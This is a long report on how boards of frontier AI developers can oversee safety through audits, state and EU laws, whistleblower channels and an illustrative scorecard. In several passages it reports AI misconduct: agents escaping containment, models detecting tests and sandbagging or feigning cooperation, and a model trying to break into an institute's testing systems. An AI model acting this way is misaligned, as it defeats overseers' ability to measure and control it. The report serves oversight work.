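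*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how much these corrections matter by comparing countries' death rates 300 days after their first reported case, holding pre-pandemic income constant.

| Deaths used in the comparison | Difference in death rate for each extra 10% on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
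| Adjusted for missing data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Adjusted for missing data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Even after both corrections, the range reaches no difference in death rates, so the evidence that the index predicted deaths at that point is borderline. The link was stronger 100 days after the first case, when each extra 10% on the index was associated with a death rate about 16% lower. A narrower indicator, the Joint External Evaluation's score for detecting outbreaks, had a stronger link with deaths than the overall index or any other score in the study, with a death rate about 27% lower.

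Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for the same two problems and used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). The vast majority of countries with strong capacities on the GHS Index had lower death rates than less prepared ones. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, which publishes the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the adjustments are reasonable.

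The index's apparent accuracy also depends on when it is tested, and rejecting it in the first few months of the pandemic would have been premature. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

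The index seems to have had modest predictive value for countries in general but to have badly overrated the one it ranked first.

### Capacity without the will to use it

The index measured what countries had more than what their leaders would do with it, which partly explains the American result. A country can have excellent laboratories and a detailed plan and still respond late because its politicians disagree or the public doesn't trust them. Rose (2021) and other members of the index's team compared the 2019 scores with excess deaths to see what information the index lacked, and their review drew attention to sociopolitical and governance factors.

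Of the three faults, this one applies most directly to AI developers. They are under the most pressure to skip a safeguard when it is most needed, such as when a model is finished, a competitor has just released a better one and the safety staff want another month. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute can observe in advance what a chief executive will do in that situation.

A company can provide some evidence of its will, though, by making costly decisions that outsiders can see. Outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's will from its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra than from any passage in its framework. But this is only one decision, and the company might choose differently if it were behind its competitors or short of money.

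Under-reporting also makes AI safety ratings hard to test. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapons filters, and OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents. If someone tested the Future of Life Institute's grades against the number of known incidents, the companies that look hardest for problems and publish what they find would seem the least safe, and a developer with no monitoring might have no incidents on record.

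### Where the comparisons break down

Even with good data on incidents, there are too few AI developers for this kind of test. The Future of Life Institute grades nine, and with nine companies a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The relationship that Goldschmidt found in July 2021 would not have been significant in a sample that small. It could take many years, or several disasters, to find out whether the grades predict incidents.

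BP and Boeing also had long records of accidents to learn from. Texas City alone had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, and aircraft makers can study decades of crashes. Engineers can use such records to estimate how often a valve or an engine fails and set a threshold accordingly. There is no record of an AI system causing a catastrophe, so the probabilities have to come from expert judgement.

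Refineries and aircraft also change slowly. The vent system at Texas City dated from the 1950s, so what engineers learned about it in one decade still applied in the next. By contrast, OpenAI's containment software was far less effective against Astra than against the previous model. A threshold based on last year's model may be worthless for this year's, even if somebody showed that it worked.

These differences matter most for numbers. An AI developer cannot use a refinery's failure rate or the weight that a health index gives to laboratories. The organisational faults depend much less on the technology. In any industry, a bonus scheme can reward the wrong measure, and a summary can obscure one bad site or model among the good ones.

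AI developers can put a model through the same simulated emergency 10,000 times to learn which warning signs come first, which BP could not do with a refinery explosion. How much they learn depends on whether the model would behave the same way outside the simulation, which is less certain if the model detects signs of a test.

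## Who checks what the board is told

The people who build and sell a model usually also produce the figures directors use to judge it. Under Magic's policy, the company's engineers test their own models. Anthropic's specialists draft its risk reports. Such staff may mislead the board even if they are honest, because a manager who writes "safeguards on" may only be repeating what a colleague told her.

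Directors can get a second account from internal auditors, outside auditors or employees who bypass their managers. The European Union's code of practice and laws in California and Illinois now call for some of this, but more of the resulting information goes to officials and the public than to boards.

### How internal audit works

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies routinely have them, but most of the AI developers that SaferAI studied scored zero for internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how a developer could set one up. A chief audit executive leads the work, which has five steps:

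1. The auditors learn the company's goals and its appetite for risk from board papers and published policies.
2. They list the risks and rate each by likelihood and impact, using past incidents and near misses.
3. They trace how each risk could lead to harm and mark the controls that should prevent it. For cyberattacks by outsiders using the model, these include capability tests, filters, monitoring and incident response.
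4. They choose which controls to examine over the next year, and the board approves the plan. In one illustration, they spend 100 days on hacking tests in the first quarter, 100 on filters in the second and 80 on incident response in the third.
5. They examine each control, report to managers and the board, and later check that managers have fixed the faults.

In the last step, the auditors assess separately whether a control would work if everyone followed it (its design) and whether everyone does follow it (its operation). They can judge design from documents, but to judge operation they need interviews, incident records and logs. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that the company had documented its procedures but people systematically failed to follow them.

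Auditors can examine the model itself, the technical systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and the results go out of date fastest. Auditing decisions is cheapest, but it can miss bad engineering at a company with good paperwork. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not patched known software flaws.

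A developer also has to decide who does its internal audits. Employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and someone who moves over from the safety team may end up auditing a control she designed. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may also want to sell consulting to the developer. Gomez and colleagues think an internal chief who brings in specialists as needed gives a developer the most flexibility. A developer can change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

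Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for AI. Anthropic's bioweapons filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, so the whole gap could have fallen between two annual audits. Even a rapid review of an urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. Continuous automated checks would find such gaps sooner, but they are expensive to build and someone has to check them too.

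### Testing one line of a scorecard

Suppose a board's scorecard says "all internal agents are monitored". OpenAI has a rule close to this, which covers training and test runs where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Following the method of Gomez and colleagues, an auditor might test the claim like this:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does "all" mean all? | Compare the scorecard with the written rule. If the rule exempts weaker models, the scorecard is wrong. |
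| Is the list of agents complete? | List every agent from records of computing use and system access, then compare this with the monitoring system's list. |
| Would the monitor catch misbehaviour? | Stage forbidden actions. Check whether an agent or an engineer could turn the monitor off. |
| Does anyone respond? | Measure the time from alert to intervention, and read the records of past alerts. |
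| Who can grant exceptions? | Read every exception from the past quarter and find out who approved it. |

The second test is the most important. An unmonitored agent does not appear in the monitoring system's records, so a manager who looks only there will always find 100% coverage.

Suppose a developer's computing records list 4,000 agent runs in a month, but its monitoring system captured only 3,700 of them, or 92.5%. Of the 300 missing runs, 20 could reach the internet. The board should worry far more about those 20 than about the other 280, which had no internet access or sensitive permissions.

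A small sample of runs could easily miss the unmonitored ones. If 1% of runs were unmonitored, an auditor who checked 60 at random would find none of them about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). Comparing the full list of runs with the full list of monitored runs is safer, and software can do it in minutes if the company keeps both.

The auditor's report would then give the finding, its likely impact, a recommendation, the name of the manager responsible for fixing it, and a deadline. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted conversation records under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. The same fault would prevent the board from learning what an unmonitored agent had done.

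### AVERI's proposal for outside auditors

Internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and outsiders rarely see their findings. Brundage's institute, AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), wants independent firms to examine developers as well. He described it as a think tank that is not looking for audit customers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He expects accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do the audits.

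Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company and not just its models, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. OpenAI's July incident at Hugging Face is an example. Several co-authors work for organisations that already test AI systems, so they may gain if audits become common.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very rough.

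| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, records of decisions and staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
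| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and short-notice inspections | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised chips |

To check the claim about monitored agents, an AAL-1 auditor could do little more than read the policy and ask staff about it. An AAL-2 auditor could compare samples of logs with computing records. A board would need an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit to be confident that the company was not deliberately hiding agents.

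Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and recommend that the leading developers move to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length and use of staff interviews, but covered only one question.

Auditors would need versions of the model without its safety filters, to see what it could do if those filters failed. They would also need incident reports, meeting notes and records of who approved what. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

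A company could also show auditors a safer model than the one it uses. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the model being examined is the one customers get.

Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when something important changed. The arrival of a stronger model has to count as such a change. For example, an auditor who had approved OpenAI's containment software because it worked against Sol would have wrongly reassured directors about Astra.

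### What the law requires by December 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an independent check for the board. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

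The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to have someone assure the board, or a similar independent body, that their handling of severe risks is adequate. A company can, for example, give this job to a head of internal audit, supported by staff and, where appropriate, outside auditors. Under this arrangement, it would also need a board committee to oversee risk and an executive who monitors risk but does not run research or products. This measure sets no schedule for the assurance and does not specify what evidence it must contain. A company might satisfy it with a yearly presentation, without anyone having tested whether its agents were monitored.

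The American laws mainly require transparency. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar except on audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). All three require developers to publish safety frameworks and send state officials catastrophic risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and deadlines for California and New York.

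| Rule | What directors must receive | What officials or the public must receive | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assurance that risk management is adequate | Officials get full reports on models, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Published 10 July 2025, for companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Anonymous staff reports every quarter | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
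| New York RAISE Act | No equivalent duty | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anonymous staff reports every quarter | Incident reports within 72 hours; later, a published framework and a redacted audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have enough power to do the job. A company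 that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It must keep the full report, but the act does not require it to give that report to its directors. They can presumably ask for it, though they may not know what the redacted passages contain. The company must also send the emergency agency a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the act does not require it to inform the board of those risks.

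The audit also leaves the quality of the company's standards largely up to the company. The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the act does not set them. An auditor could confirm that a developer had fully followed its framework even if the framework allowed far too much risk.

The audits may also come late. OpenAI expects that AI could become able to fully automate AI research within an 18-month period that ends in about March 2028. The first Illinois audits might still be under way then.

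### Employees as a second route to the board

An employee who knows that a safeguard is off can tell the board long before an annual audit would reveal it. Illinois will require large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, to update them every month on the investigation, and to share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer need not share it with that person. California's SB 53 already contains the same quarterly duty, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an addition to California's approach. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

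The channel is only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices an unmonitored agent might not qualify. The employee must also believe in good faith that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A company can accept reports from anyone about anything, and a board that wants early warnings should insist on this.

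A quarter is also a long time in AI development. If an employee had reported a problem with Astra on the day OpenAI first suspected Astra was Critical, directors might not have received the next quarterly report until two months after the release. The chair of the board's safety committee could receive urgent reports the same day, without waiting for managers to investigate.

Employees will use the channel only if they feel safe. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois has amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI act in good faith, including those who cannot use the anonymous channel.

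If directors see no reports in a quarter, it could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to speak up, as some workers were at BP's Texas City refinery. The EU Code suggests distinguishing the two by anonymously surveying staff about whether they know the reporting channel exists and feel comfortable raising concerns.

### Cost, secrecy, expertise and pay

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois law. The demand on safety staff's time may matter more, since every interview and document request interrupts their other work. Gomez and colleagues suggest reserving frequent audits for the areas that change fastest and collecting evidence automatically where possible. The expense would be much harder for a small developer to bear, which is a reason to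 match the depth of an audit to the danger of the company's models.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because someone who stole a model or learned how its defences work could do great harm. Auditors can work on the company's premises and use its computers, and Illinois lets developers forbid them to copy documents or take notes. OpenAI has given Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two models. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but don't remove it. Still, secrecy is a much better reason to redact public reports than to keep findings from directors, who have a duty to protect the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive the full reports.

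There may not be enough qualified auditors, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other experts contribute if they disclose theirs. A lead auditor could hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. The shortage is worst for tests of the models themselves, but ordinary technology auditors already know how to compare two lists of computer jobs or check who can turn off an alarm. Either check could greatly change what a board believes.

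The hardest problem is that developers pay their auditors. Illinois forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban necessary but insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In other industries, auditors often have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be difficult to meet with so few leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

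Until a better system exists, the board can at least take the choice of auditor away from the managers being audited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. A board committee could go further by appointing the auditor for a fixed term of several years, meeting the auditor without executives present, and receiving the draft report at the same time as the executives. The company would still pay the auditor, but a chief executive who disliked the findings could not quietly hire someone else.

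## Which indicators a board scorecard needs and how to combine them

Even a good auditor can only check the figures a company produces, so directors still have to decide which figures to ask for and what to do when only some are reassuring. No developer appears to have published a scorecard that covers everything Brundage meant by readiness, but existing assessments contain most of the parts.

### How the existing assessments compare

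| Assessment | Who assesses | What they measure | Who sees the result | What a bad result triggers | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, until October 2024 | The team and its senior adviser | Gaps in the company's readiness, with no published measures | Executives and the board | Nothing specified | Probably the executives, since the team seems only to have given advice |
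| Magic's policy | Magic's engineers | Coding scores and progress on the policy | The board, every quarter | Above 50%, a halt until full danger tests exist | The board can change the threshold after outside advice |
| OpenAI's 2023 scorecard | The Preparedness team | Four dangers, before and after safeguards | Advisory group, leadership and board, every month | Above medium, no release; above high, no further development | The chief executive can reject advice; the board can reverse his decision |
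| OpenAI's 2025 framework, used for Astra | OpenAI staff and some outside testers | Three dangers and the strength of safeguards | Advisory group and leadership; the board's committee can require documents | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | The chief executive can reject advice; the board can reverse his decision |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic's specialists | Four threats, safeguards and remaining risk | Board, Trust and, with redactions, the public | Plans for stronger safeguards; a delay only with good evidence about competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but some reports need the board's and Trust's approval |
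| SaferAI's scores | SaferAI's researchers | Published promises | The public | Nothing | Companies can ignore the scores |
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Conduct and promises | The public | Nothing | Companies can ignore the grades |

In all the company assessments, the developer's own staff produce most of the evidence. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have the least to gain from a launch, and they examine the company itself more closely, including its auditors and whistleblowing policies. But a poor grade from them triggers no action, so they have no power over a launch.

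Under its current framework, OpenAI promises directors fewer documents than Anthropic does under its policy, though when OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Those briefings are better than nothing, but they come from the people who decide on the releases.

The assessments also differ in how strictly a bad result restricts a release. In 2023, OpenAI could not release a model rated above medium. The company's current framework and Anthropic's policy give managers more room to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

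### What experts favoured in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, published seven months before OpenAI's first scorecard. Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered questions about whether AI developers should adopt each of 50 practices. Assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming and outside audits of models were among the most popular, each with 98% support. Respondents were much less keen on practices that involve competitors. On a scale from −2 to 2, notifying other developers scored 0.4, while assessing risks before release scored 1.9.

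The survey helps only modestly in choosing indicators because respondents could support every practice. Practices had 85% support on average, so a board that followed the survey would end up with a scorecard of about fifty lines. Respondents also took a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

About a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, which is the management of risks across a whole company and where a board scorecard would naturally belong. Experts on AI safety in 2023 evidently knew more about testing models than about informing directors. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the practices more than academics did, so the low scores that SaferAI later gave those companies probably don't reflect opposition among their safety experts.

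More recent expert opinion has a narrower focus. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people at AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities. It covers how people can audit and monitor AI systems and investigate incidents, rather than which practices a company should adopt.

### An illustrative scorecard

The scorecard below is the author's own illustration for an invented developer called Fernhill. Its thresholds are also invented, and a real company would need to justify each one.

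| Indicator | Measure | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to capability threshold | Length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, that the model completes half the time; the threshold is 100 hours | At 50 hours, training stops until the next level of safeguards works | Head of testing |
| Safeguard strength | Hours that outside experts need to get seriously harmful help from the model | Under 40 hours, no release | Head of safeguards |
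| Security | Whether hired attackers can steal a decoy model | After a theft, no training of stronger models until a repeat attempt fails | Chief security officer |
| Monitoring of internal deployment | Share of agent runs that monitors covered, checked against computing records | If any unmonitored agent could reach the internet, all agents lose internet access | Head of research computing |
| Evidence of alignment | Forbidden actions per 1,000 realistic test tasks; share of staged misbehaviour that monitors catch | If monitors catch under 90%, a person must approve every risky action | Head of alignment |
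| Incidents and response time | Serious incidents; median time from first misstep to intervention | After a serious incident, a written account to the board within two days | Head of incident response |
| Safety staff and compute | Share of promised safety posts filled; share of promised computing power delivered | Under 90% on either, the board reviews the budget | Chief financial officer |
| Authority to stop | Time the duty safety officer needs to halt a training run in a surprise drill | Over 30 minutes, or if an executive interferes, the board must approve every large run | Chief executive |

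The triggers for incidents and for staff and compute only bring a problem to the board. The other triggers are gates, and Fernhill cannot release a new model while it fails any of them. Each owner has to fix problems with their indicator, but internal auditors check the figures.

Several measures are included because a simpler one failed somewhere. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and reportedly never delivered it, so Fernhill's directors see how much computing power the safety teams received as well as how much managers promised. The drill is included because a written right to halt training may be of little use if nobody has ever exercised it. Alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend, has two measures because a low rate of observed misbehaviour is weak evidence of alignment if the monitors miss most misbehaviour.

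Fernhill's eight-line scorecard has no line for previously unknown risks, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for them. A number for such risks would be as meaningless as OpenAI's "low" for unknown unknowns. Fernhill could instead give outside testers a few weeks each year to look for whatever worries them, and describe the findings to the board in words.

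### Averages and gates

Suppose Fernhill converts each result into a score out of 100, using a rule that it set in advance. The scores are in brackets.

| Indicator | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to capability threshold | 27 hours (85) | 48 hours (50) |
| Safeguard strength | 120 hours (90) | 80 hours (80) |
| Security | Attackers failed (80) | No new test (80) |
| Monitoring of internal deployment | 92.5%; 20 unmonitored runs had internet access (20) | 99.8%; no unmonitored run had internet access (95) |
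| Evidence of alignment | 0.4 forbidden actions; monitors caught 96% (85) | 0.3 forbidden actions; monitors caught 91% (65) |
| Incidents and response time | No incidents (100) | 3 incidents; 25 minutes (50) |
| Safety staff and compute | 97% and 95% (90) | 84% and 91% (55) |
| Authority to stop | 8 minutes (90) | 11 minutes (85) |
| Average score | 80 | 70 |
| Failed gates | Monitoring | None |

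If Fernhill releases models whenever its average is at least 75, it can release one in March but not in June. Using the gates instead reverses both decisions.

The gates give the better answer in March. Twenty agents could reach the internet unmonitored, and a fully staffed safety team would not stop one of them from breaking into another company's systems. This barely lowers the average because monitoring is only one of eight lines. Even with a monitoring score of zero, the average would have been 77.5 and the release would have gone ahead. Anthropic's C+ from the Future of Life Institute has the same weakness. Fernhill could give monitoring more weight, but it would have to make up about a fifth of the total before a score of 20 pulled the average below 75.

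The average is also misleading about incidents. Fernhill recorded none in March and three in June, which lowered its score on that line by 50 points. But it extended its monitoring in between, so it may have had just as many incidents in March without knowing. Rewarding low counts also gives managers a reason not to look for incidents.

Still, the June figures should worry the directors, who could not see why from the gates alone. Fernhill's model is two hours short of the trigger on hacking, its monitors are one percentage point above their minimum, and one in six safety posts is vacant. A company can narrowly pass every gate while most things get worse. To notice this, directors need to see the results themselves and the change since the last meeting as well as the list of passes, but they don't need the average.

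Another drawback of gates is that noisy measurements can give the wrong result. If each of Fernhill's six gates had an independent 5% chance of failing by mistake in a given quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). After a few false alarms, managers will ask to repeat any test they fail. One repeat is reasonable, but if unsafe models pass a test by luck 30% of the time, an unsafe model has a 66% chance of passing within three tries. Before anyone knows a result, the board should decide how many repeats to allow.

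False alarms are a good reason to have few gates. A line should have a gate if failing it could cause irreversible harm that good results on other lines would not prevent. Theft of a model meets this test because the thieves can keep making copies that the company cannot delete. A shortage of safety staff usually doesn't, since the company can hire people or slow down its other work. A shortage bad enough to matter should also show up in slower responses or weaker safeguards.

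### How much can change between meetings

Fernhill's results on hacking tasks are given as a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

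Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 27-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours. Nor does it mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every 27-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

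On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If this continues, the time horizon will grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly board meetings. A 27-hour horizon would become about 48 hours after three months, 86 hours after six and 270 hours after a year. At the older pace of doubling roughly every seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, it would reach only about 36 hours after three months.

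These figures are extrapolations. Capabilities also rise in jumps when companies release new models, so a board might see no change one quarter and a tripling the next.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems to be more reliable than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 each quarter. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the growth rate, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

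Equal growth factors may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more regularly with task length above 30 minutes, so this problem may matter less to a board that tracks longer tasks.

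METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from general benchmark scores, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A director who took "27 hours" to mean that an AI could do half of the company's three-day jobs would be badly wrong. A developer should also measure the horizon on its own tasks. Tidy tasks may reflect the danger from hacking more closely, though, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attack worked.

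A quarterly scorecard is already out of date on the day of the meeting. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its tests on a model. If the tests take two weeks and directors receive their papers a week before they meet, the newest figure is three weeks old at the meeting. Just before the next meeting, it is almost four months old and the true horizon may be twice as long. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first suspecting it was Critical, so all of this could have happened between two quarterly meetings.

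Monthly meetings would help, but well-placed triggers would help more. If Fernhill's model keeps improving at METR's rate, it will pass the 50-hour trigger about a week after the June meeting and the 100-hour threshold in just under four months. If the next level of safeguards takes six months to build, a 50-hour trigger is too late. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so the trigger should have been set at about 31 hours (100 ÷ 3.2), which the model passed well before June.

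A trigger also has to work when the board is not in session. Fernhill's head of testing could have a standing order to stop training when the trigger is reached and tell the chair of the board's safety committee the same day. The committee could then meet within a couple of days, and training would stay stopped until it voted to lift the halt.

### Measures that become targets

People who know that the board watches a number will work to improve it, sometimes without improving what it is meant to measure. BP's attention to injury rates is a serious example. AI developers have a newer version of the problem because they can train a model directly on whatever they measure.

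The research group Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had explicitly targeted these subjects, where computers can easily check answers and reward a model for correct ones. The progress is real, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

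With a capability score, directors are likely to overestimate how good a model is at everything else, but with a safeguard score they are likely to overestimate how well the public is protected, which is more dangerous. For example, Fernhill's head of safeguards could raise the number of hours that experts need by training the model to resist last quarter's attacks or by hiring less skilled experts.

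The simplest remedy is for someone other than the owner to choose the tests and the testers. Auditors can also keep some attacks secret and report the results for known and new attacks separately. If the model resists 98% of known attacks but only 80% of new ones, the 80% figure better predicts how it will do against a real attacker. The 18-point gap is a rough measure of how much the known attacks have lost their value as a test.

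People inevitably learn about secret tests, so auditors have to keep writing new ones, and directors then can't compare one quarter with the next. A compromise is to keep half of the tests the same for a year and replace the other half every quarter.

### Tests that wear out

A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. METR's earlier set of tasks reached this point in 2026. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

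The interval becomes so wide because METR finds the horizon by seeing where a model starts to fail. If it fails only a handful of the longest tasks, a single lucky success can change the estimate substantially. The human times for those tasks are also uncertain, because in January METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Replacing a saturated test is slow and expensive. For example, having two experts each attempt 30 tasks of 50 hours would take 3,000 hours of skilled work, not including the time to write the tasks. With horizons doubling every few months, the new test might be useful for less than a year.

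A scorecard can at least give directors early warning that a test is becoming too easy to measure further progress. Fernhill could show, next to each test result, the share of the test that its best model passes, and commission a harder test when that share reaches, say, 70%. If the harder test is not ready when the old one becomes too easy, the company should report the result as unknown. Managers will be tempted to keep reporting the last usable figure, but directors would then see a flat line and conclude that nothing had changed.

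### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that detects a test may hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, or appear more cooperative than it is. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this undermines the evidence from tests and gets harder to notice as models improve, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing it.

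Models can also inflate a result by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. According to AISI, a model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

If tests become less reliable, a developer can rely more on monitoring its models in real use, but monitoring is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. OpenAI had already seen this in Astra's written reasoning. A board could therefore lose confidence in its test results and in its usual way of checking them at the same time.

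Fernhill can partly adjust for evaluation awareness by separating out the test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose its June figure of 0.3 forbidden actions per 1,000 tasks comes from 3 forbidden actions in 10,000 runs. The model expressed this suspicion in 9,000 of those runs, and all three forbidden actions happened in the other 1,000. The rate in those 1,000 runs is 3 per 1,000, ten times the scorecard figure.

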